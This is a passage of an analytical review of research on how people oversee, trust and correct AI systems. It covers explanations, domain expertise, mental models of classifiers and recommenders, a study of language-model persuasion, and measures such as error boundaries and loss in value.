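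Experts also made mistakes. One question described a man whose book first appeared with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed an extract saying that the preface to Copernicus's book was not by him. Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers before they had seen half the question. The researchers blame the word "not", which has no bearing on the answer but reads like a contradiction. On another question, about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, the evidence helped. Three experts who saw an extract about his refusal to pay a poll tax answered correctly before the halfway point, while the earliest correct answer from an expert who didn't see it came 72% of the way through the question.

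### Choosing explanations for each player

Since different explanations suited different people, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, had a program choose them for each player and question. The guesses now came from a BERT-based model about as accurate as the expert players, and the current best guess was always visible. The researchers also added an explanation called Autopilot, which turned the guess red when the model was confident enough to buzz. The program chose among twenty combinations of explanations by predicting which would give the player the best score on that question. It updated its predictions as the player went on, and sometimes tried a less familiar combination to learn more about it.

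Twenty experts played 144 questions in a tournament, and twenty crowd workers answered 60 questions each, playing individually. Earlier correct answers scored higher, with 0.3 for an answer halfway through a question and 0.05 for one at the end. Among players with a computer teammate, those for whom the program chose the explanations did best in both groups. The experts also beat the model playing by itself, so they must have added their own knowledge or overruled the model at the right moments.

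Without explanations, the crowd workers did far worse than the model. With explanations chosen by the program, they roughly equalled it, which was only slightly better than when they saw every explanation. They could have done as well by buzzing whenever the guess turned red, so there is no sign that their own judgment corrected more mistakes than it introduced. However, only twenty crowd workers took part, spread over several conditions. Each answered only 60 questions, about as many as the program needed with the experts before it settled on which explanations to prefer.

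### Knowledge of the subject and early errors

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, used insect identification, where knowledge is harder to fake than in trivia. They showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly produced by an image classifier. There was no classifier. An entomologist on the team wrote the names, and the researchers made 19 of them right and 21 wrong, an accuracy of 47.5%. She also marked the parts of each picture she would use to identify the animal, and the researchers presented these marks as the system's explanation.

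The analysis covered 111 people. The experienced group had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. The novices were university students with little or no familiarity with insects, though most were studying computing and so had experience with computers. Half of each group saw all the correct labels before the wrong ones, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. Everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five pictures and estimated its accuracy at the end.

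The order of correct and incorrect labels made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders, even though most of the labels were wrong. When experienced participants saw the correct labels first, they began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change in their own words. When they saw the errors first, their trust started low and hardly recovered, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Of the 27 participants in this group, only 8 reported a slight rise in trust, 11 said they had never trusted the system, and 5 said their trust had fallen even though the system's accuracy was improving. One participant noticed the improvement but found the earlier misidentifications "too scandalous".

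Low trust was reasonable for a system that was wrong more than half the time. But early errors can have a lasting effect on a person's view of a system, and someone who has decided it is unreliable may stop judging each label on its merits when correcting it.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the novices' high trust to their inability to spot errors. That is likely, but they infer it from trust ratings and accuracy estimates and don't report how many wrong labels each group caught. The explanations gave the novices little help, because the marks always showed where an entomologist would look, so the explanation looked sensible even when the label was wrong. A real classifier that confused two species might have highlighted a leaf in the background, which even a novice could question.

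### When rejecting good advice costs more

An expert who rejects a correct output and a novice who accepts a wrong one each make one mistake, but how many mistakes each habit causes depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose an expert catches 80% of a model's errors but also rejects 10% of its correct outputs, while a more trusting novice catches only 30% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct outputs. Both correct every error they catch and replace every correct output they reject with a wrong answer. The number of wrong answers left after they check 1,000 outputs is as follows.

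| Who checks the outputs | Model wrong on 100 of 1,000 | Model wrong on 400 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 400 |
| The expert | 20 missed + 90 added = 110 | 80 missed + 60 added = 140 |
| The novice | 70 missed + 18 added = 88 | 280 missed + 12 added = 292 |

The expert is a much better choice for the poor model but makes the good model's answers slightly worse. Checking helps only if the errors caught outnumber the correct outputs rejected. With this expert, that happens only when the model is wrong more than one time in nine. The figures are invented, but a developer can measure how often a real person catches errors and rejects correct outputs by mixing in some outputs whose correct answers are known.

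As a model improves, it makes fewer errors for a person to catch and produces more correct outputs that she might reject by mistake. Someone whose corrections used to improve the model's answers can therefore start to make them worse, even if her judgment has not changed.

### Does more experience help?

It would be convenient if people with more experience simply did better. Medicine is a good place to check, because researchers there often recruit both junior and senior doctors. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people used a medical model with explanations. Twenty-five of them included people with different levels of experience, but only five analysed what difference it made, and four others examined experience in some other way. Of these nine, four looked at how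 well people performed, and they disagree:

- In a study of tumours in ultrasound images, senior physicians did better than junior ones.
- In a study of lung-function tests, the groups did not differ significantly.
- In a study of melanoma diagnosis, adding explanations to the model's advice helped the most experienced dermatologists most, while the least experienced declined most.
- In a fourth study, residents and specialists differed when they worked without explanations.

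Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that some less experienced participants may have tried harder because they saw the study as a chance to test their skills. The studies also used different models and explanations, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies in the review had 16 participants or fewer.

These results don't contradict the insect study's, because they concern a much narrower range of knowledge. The review excluded 18 studies whose participants had no relevant knowledge, such as laypeople asked to judge a breast-cancer model. A resident is a trained doctor, so the comparison is between people who could all recognise many of the model's mistakes. Some knowledge of the subject may be necessary, but more may not always be better. Performance here also means reaching the right diagnosis, which a senior physician can do without noticing anything about the model. Knowledge of machine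 learning could matter too, but most of the studies didn't record it, and only 9 of the 116 groups of participants were known to have both kinds of knowledge.

The melanoma result counts most against the idea that explanations can make up for a lack of experience, because the people who most needed help did worse with explanations. Similarly, in the Quizbowl study, experts but not novices gained from combining explanations.

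### Being persuaded by a language model

Each of those systems gave an answer and perhaps some supporting material, but a language model can also argue for its answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) recruited 240 people on Prolific who had invested in shares before. The participants ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and then ranked them again. The researchers told the model which ranking to defend and rotated through all six possible rankings, so the ranking it defended did not depend on the companies' merits.

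The distance between two rankings was the total number of places by which the companies' positions differed. If the model defended A, B, C and a participant began with B, A, C, the distance was 2, and swapping A and B moved her 2 towards the model's ranking. The 152 people who called themselves beginners or intermediate investors moved 1.40 towards it on average, and the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert moved 0.96. The difference of 0.44 is equivalent to 22 more such swaps per 100 people in the less expert group.

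The difference in movement is suggestive at best. The researchers compared the groups on seven measures of decisions, and with seven independent tests there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the difference in movement was no longer significant. The difference in how many people changed their ranking at all (52.0% of the less expert group and 38.6% of the more expert) was not significant either. Participants also gave eight ratings of the model and its influence on them, and across all fifteen measures, three differences remained significant after correction. The less expert participants felt more influenced by the model (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7), and their confidence in their ranking rose more (8.8 points against 4.0 out of 100). The more expert participants rated the model as more ethical and sincere (5.46 against 4.75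 out of 7).

The task also had no correct ranking, so moving towards the model's choice was not an error, and the study can't show that novices accept bad advice. It does show that people yielded to a position the researchers had assigned by rotation. They might also have yielded to a wrong position, but finding out would require a separate test with a known answer.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that people can notice a problem with a model and still be swayed by it. People who began further from the model's ranking judged it less correct but still moved further towards it, partly because they had further to go. Half the participants heard arguments tailored to their own circumstances, such as their job or income. This raised the share who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, but did not detectably change how correct or trustworthy they found the model. Ratings of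 trust can therefore miss a large change in behaviour, which is another reason for studies like the one on insects to count the errors people accept.

### Helping novices to see an error

Another approach is to change the question so that people need less knowledge to answer it. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. They recruited 98 native English speakers on Prolific. For each digit, participants saw the answer from a small image-recognition network and three training images of the digit the network had chosen, and rated how correct the answer was.

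The usual method picks the training images that the network treats as most similar to the new one, which can hide a mistake. If the network classifies a 4 as a 7, the most similar 7s are likely to be badly written ones that look like a 4, which makes the wrong answer seem plausible. Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection picks typical 7s instead, so the new image looks out of place beside them.

To do this, it first uses LIME and a related method to find the regions that matter most to the network's decisions about each digit. Each region becomes a mask M, which keeps the pixels inside the region and blanks out the rest. It then builds a standard image P of the digit by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images. Apart from a constant that the researchers set to 1, the score for a training image N is

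L = Σ ‖M ⊙ (N − P)‖²

A training image's score is the sum, over all the masks, of the squared differences between that image and the standard image inside each region. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

The test used 36 digits, half of which the network had misread. People who saw typical examples rated the wrong answers 2.49 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.83 for people who saw the most similar examples. The difference of 0.34 is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Ratings of the right answers were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35, so typical examples did not have the harmful effect of making people more suspicious of correct answers. Ford and Keane also report that typical examples made judgments faster and more accurate. Even so, people who saw the most similar examples already rated right answers 1.52 points higher than wrong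 ones, and typical examples widened that gap to 1.84.

A printed chart of example digits might have worked as well. The formula, as written, doesn't include the new image, so the method ranks the training images in the same order for every digit that the network classifies as a 7. Unless an earlier step narrows the candidates, everyone sees the same three sevens each time. Comparing the method with a printed chart would show whether the more elaborate selection helps people more.

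The method also depends on differences that an untrained eye can see. Someone who doesn't know Kannada can still judge whether two shapes match, but a layperson may not be able to tell a melanoma from a harmless growth, even with typical examples alongside. Typical examples are also less useful than similar ones for understanding why the network made its mistake. A person can see from three well-formed sevens that the answer is wrong, but the odd sevens that the network treated as most similar might help identify which training images to relabel or remove.

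## How users form a mental model of the system

A user starts forming her mental model of a system before she sees any output, because she expects a new program to work like programs she already knows or like a person doing the same job. She then adds some beliefs and drops others as she watches the program work. She may also read an explanation, if the designers provide one.

The difference between functional and structural mental models matters most when something goes wrong. A functional model of an online radio station that chooses songs for its listener includes the belief that a low rating makes a song less likely to be played again. A structural model might include the belief that the program finds similar artists by comparing the words people use to describe them. Only the structural model helps a listener work out why a station based on a folk singer keeps playing a metal band. People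 may describe both as "Nordic", in which case she should tell the program to avoid that word instead of rating the band's songs down one by one.

### What people learn from use alone

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) followed eight office workers for six weeks to see whether their beliefs improved with experience. The researchers put a screen outside each of four managers' offices in a university's human resources department. Each screen's colour ranged from green (free to talk) to red. A statistical model set the colour based on computer activity, nearby wireless networks and sound in the room. It had learned each manager's habits over three months in which the managers reported hourly how interruptible they were. The workers reported to these managers and knew nothing about programming or machine learning. The researchers interviewed them once before the screens went up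 and four times afterwards.

Before the study, the workers looked at the office door, listened for voices and sometimes checked the manager's online calendar to decide whether to interrupt. The system could detect voices, but not whether the door was open, what appointments were in the calendar or whether the manager was in the room. Yet the calendar was one of the inputs workers most often believed it used. They seem to have assumed that the system relied on the same evidence they did.

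Workers dropped some of these beliefs over the following weeks, without learning new facts. They named fewer inputs but still got about two right, so a larger share of their list was correct. Their reasons for ruling out inputs weren't always good. One worker correctly ruled out cameras because they would be "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the colour had not changed after she talked to her manager in the office.

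Beliefs about how the system combined its inputs hardly changed. Two workers thought it applied a fixed series of yes-or-no rules, and two thought it identified the manager's current activity and looked it up in a ranked list. Three thought it compared current activity with past averages, which was closest to the truth. The eighth worker believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen showed red but the manager was free, this worker assumed the manager had finished her task and forgotten to press the key.

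This worker's screen also displayed up to three inputs that had contributed most to the current colour, such as keyboard activity. The worker thought they were the manager's justification for the colour she had picked. Half the workers had this display, and it made no detectable difference to their beliefs. By the next interview, they had usually forgotten any inputs they learned from it, except sound. Tullio and colleagues suggest that the display's explanation was too low-level, since it named inputs without showing how the system related them to one another or to the training data.

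With only about four people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Describing the whole system at every interview may also have encouraged people to repeat their earlier answers. Several workers had little confidence in their own account by the end, so they may have kept it because they had no better one.

In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues tested the effect of giving users a better explanation of a system at the start. Their 62 participants, only one of whom knew any computer science, used an online radio service called AuPair. They could rate songs, say what was wrong with them, or tell a station to prefer or avoid a description such as "garage rock". Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Half then had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, including where it got its descriptions of artists, how it measured the importance of each word in them and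 what it could detect in an audio file. Both groups then used AuPair in their own time for five days.

The people with the longer tutorial did better on questions about which action would achieve a given goal, both on the first day and on the fifth. Neither group's average score changed significantly between those days. But the people with the shorter tutorial became more certain that they understood the system, and their certainty rating rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the last. The other group's rating was then 5.3, so the two groups were now about equally confident, although the people with the longer tutorial still knew more.

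AuPair was hard to learn from because it didn't explain its choices while people were using it. Kulesza and colleagues cite another study in which people did learn the most important facts about a gesture-recognition system by using it repeatedly. Someone who waves at a sensor sees the result at once, but someone who changes a radio station's settings may have to hear several songs to learn what the change did.

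### First impressions

People learn about a system from what they see it do, so the order in which they see it do things can affect what they believe. Psychologists call the tendency to stick close to early information anchoring. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested for anchoring with a neural network that searched 30 cooking videos for a chosen action, object and location. They analysed results from 110 university students, who used the search tool to check whether the cooks followed kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

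Four of the rules involved things the network recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. About half the students began with the network's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. In each group, about half also saw explanations that showed the relevant parts of the video, what the network had detected there and how confident it was.

Students who saw the network's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules than students who saw its strengths first. However, they underestimated how well the network recognised the things it was good at, which the other group judged more accurately. Nourani and colleagues attribute the other group's additional mistakes to relying on the tool too much. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. People who expect errors may be better at catching them, but they may also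 try to repair parts of the model that work.

Tiredness could have contributed, because the students who began with the strengths reached the hard rules last. It was probably a minor factor, since the task took only about 20 minutes, but a group that saw the two kinds of rule mixed together would have helped to test this.

The explanations did not remove the effect of order or significantly reduce mistakes. In a separate test, students predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. With or without explanations, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions. People who used AuPair for five days had similarly become more confident without learning more.

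In the earlier insect study, by contrast, the order of right and wrong labels did not significantly affect novices' trust. The two results are compatible, because a failure can only affect users who notice it. Far more people can see that a video contains no pineapple than can tell that a beetle has the wrong name.

Nourani and colleagues suggest introducing people to a system through a guided session that shows mainly its strengths, along with occasional errors and the reasons for them. They did not test such a session.

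### Sound and complete explanations

An explanation can itself create a false belief, either by misdescribing the system (a lack of soundness) or by leaving part of it out (a lack of completeness). Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, took both terms from formal logic and studied them separately, because a designer can change one without the other. (In the 2012 study, "soundness" referred to the accuracy of a person's mental model, not of an explanation.)

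Suppose a recipe app gives a dish 2 points for each ingredient it shares with the recipes a person has saved, 5 points if it takes less than half an hour to make, and up to 6 points for its popularity that week. A lentil soup gets 6 points for three shared ingredients, 5 for speed and 6 for popularity. Its total is 17, and no other dish has more than 10.

A sound but incomplete explanation would mention only the 6 points the soup earned for sharing three ingredients with her saved recipes. This is true, but it suggests that ingredients decide everything. If she gets tired of the soup, she may delete every saved recipe that contains one of the three ingredients. The soup then drops to 11 points and still comes first.

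A complete but unsound explanation would cover all three factors but present them as tests that every suggested dish must pass. The soup passes them all, so it doesn't reveal the mistake, and she now believes that the app only suggests quick dishes. When it later suggests a three-hour stew, which has 10 points for ingredients and 4 for popularity, she may report an error even though the app added the points correctly.

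The 2013 study varied soundness and completeness with a working music recommender and 17 people who had no background in computer science. The recommender searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose taste best matched a participant's, and chose artists those listeners had played. It then chose songs with 100 decision trees, each checking features such as tempo and loudness in turn. Participants listened to up to eight songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the program had picked each song. The researchers scored their understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

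| Type of explanation | Account of each song | Similar listeners shown | Flow chart of the whole process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Four of the 100 real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores; most trust |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | No | Most scores near the bottom |
| High soundness, low completeness | Four of the 100 real trees | 5 | No | Some of the worst scores |
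| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average score; three lowest trust ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness mattered more than soundness. People with highly complete explanations named more of the features the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). High soundness on its own seemed to hinder people, because they spent their time on the complicated trees. Those who saw the real trees looked at the flow chart about half as often as those who saw a single feature, and expressed more questions and doubts in their accounts.

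This is limited evidence for a general rule, because each group had only four or five members and no group received an explanation low in both qualities. The scoring may also have favoured complete explanations, since people with a flow chart had more material for making correct statements, but that can't explain why they named fewer false features. Not all of the extra information helped. The more complete explanations included the program's confidence in each song, which only two participants mentioned.

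One participant whose explanations had low soundness kept reading that a song was chosen for its loudness, and could not understand why the program never used anything else. People in her group distrusted their explanations and also wrongly rated them as incomplete. They seem to have formed one overall opinion of the explanations instead of judging soundness and completeness separately.

Every participant at some point assumed the program had information it lacked, such as the tone of a singer's voice, although they all had a full list of its features. One read the list several times and still asked whether the program considered lyrics. People notice voices and lyrics when they listen to music, so they may expect a program that recommends music to do the same, as the office workers did with the calendar.

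### The principles of explanatory debugging

In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues turned these findings into design principles for systems that people correct. In their approach, called explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions and the person corrects it by changing the explanation. The first three principles in the table are about explaining, and the other four are about correcting. The prototype sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders.

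| Principle | How the prototype applied it | Evidence from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Showed the words and folder sizes behind each prediction | No separate test |
| Be complete | Listed every word the classifier could use | People learned the words but mostly missed the folder sizes |
| Don't overwhelm | Started with ten words | No detectable increase in perceived workload |
| Be actionable | Let people add, remove or reweight words in the explanation | On average people added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and made 18.3 adjustments |
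| Be reversible | Had an undo button | No separate test |
| Always honour feedback | Updated the classifier after every correction | No separate test |
| Show incremental changes | Marked rises and falls with arrows | No separate test |

Forty of the study's 77 participants used this prototype for half an hour. The other 37 could only label messages, in a version without the explanations or the tools for changing them. Because the two versions differed in both ways, the experiment can't show how much each principle contributed. Some of the untested principles draw on other research, such as the finding that owners of thermostats that learn from their users tended to stop giving feedback when it appeared to have no effect.

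Afterwards, participants took a test in which they read short messages and explained why a classifier would sort each one a certain way. People with the full prototype scored 15.8 out of 24 on average, compared with 10.4 for those who could only label. Both groups did well when the deciding word was obviously related to the topic. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection, on which the full-prototype group averaged 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. When the deciding factor was the size of the folders, the full-prototype group averaged only 1.8 out of 8 and the others 0.6.

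The full-prototype group could also see a chart of the important words during the test. Their higher score therefore partly reflects how well they could read a chart, and may exaggerate how much they had learned about the classifier. They still had to accept that an irrelevant-looking word could decide the answer, and many people in the other group did not accept this.

The full-prototype group also built better classifiers, with an average F1 of 0.85 against 0.77 for the label-only group. But when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. People in the label-only group had labelled 182 messages on average, compared with 47 in the full-prototype group. So people who can say which words matter need fewer labels, but enough labels can make up for not knowing how the classifier works.

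Across all 77 people, those who scored higher on understanding tended to have better classifiers. The rank correlation was 0.28 (1 would be a perfect match), so differences in understanding account for about 8% of the differences in classifier rank. Even this may overstate the effect of understanding. The full prototype gave people better explanations, which could have raised their understanding scores, and better tools, which could have improved their classifiers, even if understanding had no influence on the corrections. Correlations within each group would be more informative.

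The 2012 radio experiment found an equally weak connection. There was no correct playlist to compare with, so Kulesza and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Their understanding of AuPair at the end predicted neither answer. People whose understanding had improved most over the five days were more likely to find the effort worthwhile, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation. The longer tutorial had another benefit, as 22 of the 30 people who took it became more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't.

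### Understanding a system and predicting it

Users correct a system based on a guess about how it will respond. But Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* that people can get better at describing a system without getting better at predicting what it will do.

The researchers began with the idea that people approach problems differently. Some read everything before they act, while others pick out what looks useful. People also differ in their attitudes to risk, their confidence with computers, their reasons for using technology, and whether they prefer to learn by following a process or by trying things out. A development team went through its own software from the point of view of Abi, a fictional user who is cautious, thorough and unsure of her computer skills, and noted where she would get stuck. The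 researchers then made 13 of the changes the team proposed.

The software showed two AI players competing at a larger version of noughts and crosses, with 36 squares and four in a row to win. One player used a neural network to score each square by the estimated chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and usually chose a square with a high score. The redesigned version added the exact percentages and a list of the five best squares. Thirty-four people used the original version and 35 used the redesign, and none of them had ever taken an AI course.

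People with the redesign averaged 129 points for their written descriptions of the player, compared with 109 for the others. They were more likely to recognise that the player chose high-scoring squares and ignored its opponent's moves, and less likely to call it random. The difference in scores was only just significant (p = 0.049) in a one-tailed test, which doesn't check whether the redesign made descriptions worse. A two-tailed test would give about 0.098, above the usual limit of 0.05. Hamid and colleagues justify the one-tailed test by pointing out that earlier studies of this design method all found improvements, but they also say none of those studies involved an AI system.

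The improvement was clearer among women, whose average score rose significantly, from 99 to 127.5 (two-tailed test). Men's scores did not change significantly, and the gap between men's and women's median scores narrowed from 44 points to 24. Two-thirds of the women had more in common with Abi than with her opposite, a fictional user who takes risks and learns by tinkering. However, no single difference in problem-solving style produced a significant result.

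Participants also predicted the player's next move 17 times. The redesign didn't make these predictions more accurate, and may have made them slightly worse. The list of best squares came from the player's previous turn, before the opponent had moved. For one move, the right square was missing from the list, and only 8 of the 35 people with the redesign predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 with the original. Participants who knew that the player preferred high scores could still be wrong, because they applied this knowledge to outdated figures. A designer could have warned them by labelling the list with the turn it came from.

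### Mental models of a writing assistant

Each of these systems was simple enough to describe in some detail. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) pointed out that describing a neural network as a decision tree sacrifices soundness, and that showing only ten of a model's 10,000 features sacrifices completeness. Any description of a large language model short enough to read sacrifices a good deal of completeness and probably some soundness. People also have very different expectations of these models. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some people regarded language models as helpful tools and others as suspicious actors.

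Their own experiment tested whether a structural mental model helps people supervise an assistant that suggests the next sentence as they write. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools, so that existing beliefs would interfere less. Each participant watched one of two videos. Both explained how to use the assistant, and one also explained how it worked. Participants then wrote a job cover letter under time pressure. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions to see who would catch them.

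Rismani and colleagues expected the structural video to make people more careful. Those who watched it understood the assistant better and rated it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The researchers suspect that understanding the assistant made people trust it more than they should have.

The type of mistake may also have mattered. Language models rarely misspell words, so anyone who learns how they work has reason to check the facts and not the spelling. The people with the most accurate expectations of a normal assistant would then miss the planted mistakes. Invented qualifications or a wrong company name would be a fairer test, because someone who knows that the model predicts likely text has a reason to look for them.

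The result also needs repeating with more people. In a pilot with eight participants, the difference went the other way. Grammatical errors appeared in 11% of the suggestions the structural group accepted and 22% of those the functional group accepted. The researchers used that large difference to choose the sample size for the main experiment, which could therefore reliably detect only a large effect.

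Participants' sense of control seemed to depend more on what the interface let them do than on what they knew about the assistant. They could request suggestions, edit them and type instructions. A person can do all of this and feel in charge of the letter without reading the suggestions closely enough to notice a spelling mistake.

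## Testing what users believe about the system

Before acting on someone's corrections, a developer can check whether they understand the system. The developer can ask them to describe it, predict its output or predict when it will be wrong. The developer can also observe when they accept its advice. These checks can give very different results, even for the simple classifier that sorts messages into gardening and cycling folders.

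A user's description of the system shows the belief itself, such as the mistaken idea that the classifier recognises topics. The other checks can miss a false belief. The office worker who thought a manager set the screen's colour by hand might have predicted the colour quite well, because a busy manager would also choose red. But a description depends on how well the user can put knowledge into words and on what the researcher gives credit for. A user may also know that the classifier counts words and symbols but be unable to work out how it will classify a message containing both "soil" and a tilde.

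Asking a user to predict which folder the classifier will choose tests whether she can apply what she believes about it. But she can often do well just by knowing the subject. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, a user who names the correct folder for every message will score 80%, even if she has no idea how the classifier works.

Asking users to predict which messages a classifier will misfile is the most direct test of whether they can anticipate its mistakes, because knowing the right folder isn't enough to answer. The test doesn't show why they expect those mistakes. A user may have noticed that the classifier keeps misfiling one friend's messages without realizing that the tildes the friend types cause the errors.

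Watching what a user accepts and changes is the test closest to ordinary use, but her choices reflect her knowledge of gardening and the consequences of a mistake as well as her beliefs about the classifier. She can move a message about soil to the right folder without knowing why the classifier filed it under cycling. For corrections that change the model, a developer could also ask what she expects to happen when she removes the tilde. Kulesza and colleagues came close to this in 2012 when they asked radio listeners which action would achieve a given goal.

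*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies of what people believe about AI systems. It finds that the type of system and the customs of each research community influenced the choice of method more than any theory of mental models did. Some studies evaluated people's grasp of one particular system, while others collected popular theories about a whole class of systems. Besides interviews and prediction tests, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list methods such as thinking aloud, free drawing and card sorting, each based on its own assumptions about what a mental model is.

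Two studies that both report better mental models may have measured different things. For example, Hamid and colleagues' redesign of their noughts-and-crosses player appeared to succeed when they tested users' descriptions of the player but to fail when they tested users' predictions.

### Two error rates

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 80 of them correct, and users predict which ones are correct. User A predicts that all 100 are. User B identifies 70 of the 80 correct outputs and 15 of the 20 errors. User C identifies 65 of the correct outputs and 15 of the errors.

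| | Correct outputs doubted | Errors missed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80% |
| User B | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 85% |
| User C | 15 of 80 (18.75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 80% |

A and C have the same score, although C finds three-quarters of the errors and A finds none. B is only five points ahead of A. The overall score hides these differences because correct outputs outnumber errors four to one. As in the earlier comparison of an expert and a novice, the result changes when the system improves. If 95 outputs were correct and A and B kept the same error rates, A would score 95% and B about 87%.

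Averaging the two success rates is fairer to B, who gets 81% against A's 50%. But someone who expects every output to be wrong also gets 50%, and would change all 80 correct outputs, whereas A would change none. A developer needs to know whether a person tends to change correct outputs or miss errors, because the two mistakes call for different remedies. A second person can catch B's 10 mistaken objections by checking the 25 outputs B objected to, but finding the five errors B missed requires checking the other 75.

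Both rates need to be measured on enough cases. With only 20 errors in the test, B's true rate of finding them could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Adding errors would narrow that range but could also teach people to expect more errors than they will meet in practice.

### The error boundary

The error boundary is the line between the inputs a system gets right and the inputs it gets wrong. The gardening classifier's decision boundary separates the messages it files under gardening from those it files under cycling, whereas its error boundary might separate the gardening messages that contain a tilde from all other messages. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function that gives "true" or "false" for each input, depending on whether the system's output is correct. A user's mental model is her own version of this function, based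 on the features she can see.

"Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance" tested whether people could learn an AI system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Mechanical Turk workers watched objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line while an AI system called Marvin advised whether each one was defective. The software chose the rule for defects at random, so knowledge of the subject was no help and workers couldn't be expected to judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's advice or press a button that computed the right answer, and they saw the result after every choice. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

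Accepting Marvin's advice, like buzzing in Quizbowl, has a break-even point. It is worthwhile on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

These rewards separate the users in the earlier example much better than their scores do. Over the same 100 outputs, User A would earn 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents, the same as someone who never trusted the system, while User B would earn 70 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 200 cents.

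Workers' earnings gradually approached the maximum as they learned when Marvin failed, though the learning could be uneven. Marvin was wrong about all small circles, but one worker first learned to reject its answers only for the small red ones. After some costly mistakes with small blue circles, the worker began rejecting Marvin's answers for those too, made one more mistake with a small red one, and from then on rejected its answers for every small circle.

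Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features.

Irregular errors also made learning harder. In versions where Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and never on any others, workers still improved with practice. In another version, where it failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, only about half the workers made the best choice, and they hardly improved. The rewards may partly explain this. Accepting advice on an object outside the rule was now worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4, so a worker who gave up and always pressed the button lost very little.

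The study probably overstates how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and removed the lowest-performing quarter of their data as spam, which may have excluded people who tried to learn the boundary and failed. Unlike the workers, most users don't find out immediately whether each output was right.

Even so, the results give developers a reason to consider more than accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate model can be the better choice if people can learn where it fails. A simple error boundary is also easier to report. "It misfiles gardening messages with tildes" is more useful to a developer than a list of misfiled messages.

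### Loss in value

When a system has many possible outputs, marking users' predictions only as right or wrong treats a near miss the same as a prediction that is far off. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) had 86 people who did not study computer science predict four moves by a neural network. The network played the 36-square version of noughts and crosses that Hamid and colleagues also used. Ten of the 86 predicted the first move correctly, three the second and three the third. About 90% correctly predicted the fourth, which won the game.

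Three correct answers out of 86 is about what random guessing would produce. But 62% of the participants chose the same square for the second move, one of the four that the network rated highest, so they understood something about the network that the usual scoring did not measure.

Loss in value gives partial credit. The network assigns each square a value V, its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. If it plays square a and the participant predicted square b, then

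loss in value = V(a) − V(b)

For the first move, the best square had a value of 0.2118 and the second best 0.2009, so predicting the second best meant a loss of 0.0109. For the second move, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same mistake meant a loss of 0.0427. A related measure, loss in rank, counts how many places the predicted square is below the chosen one. It is 1 in both cases, so it does not show how much closer the first decision was.

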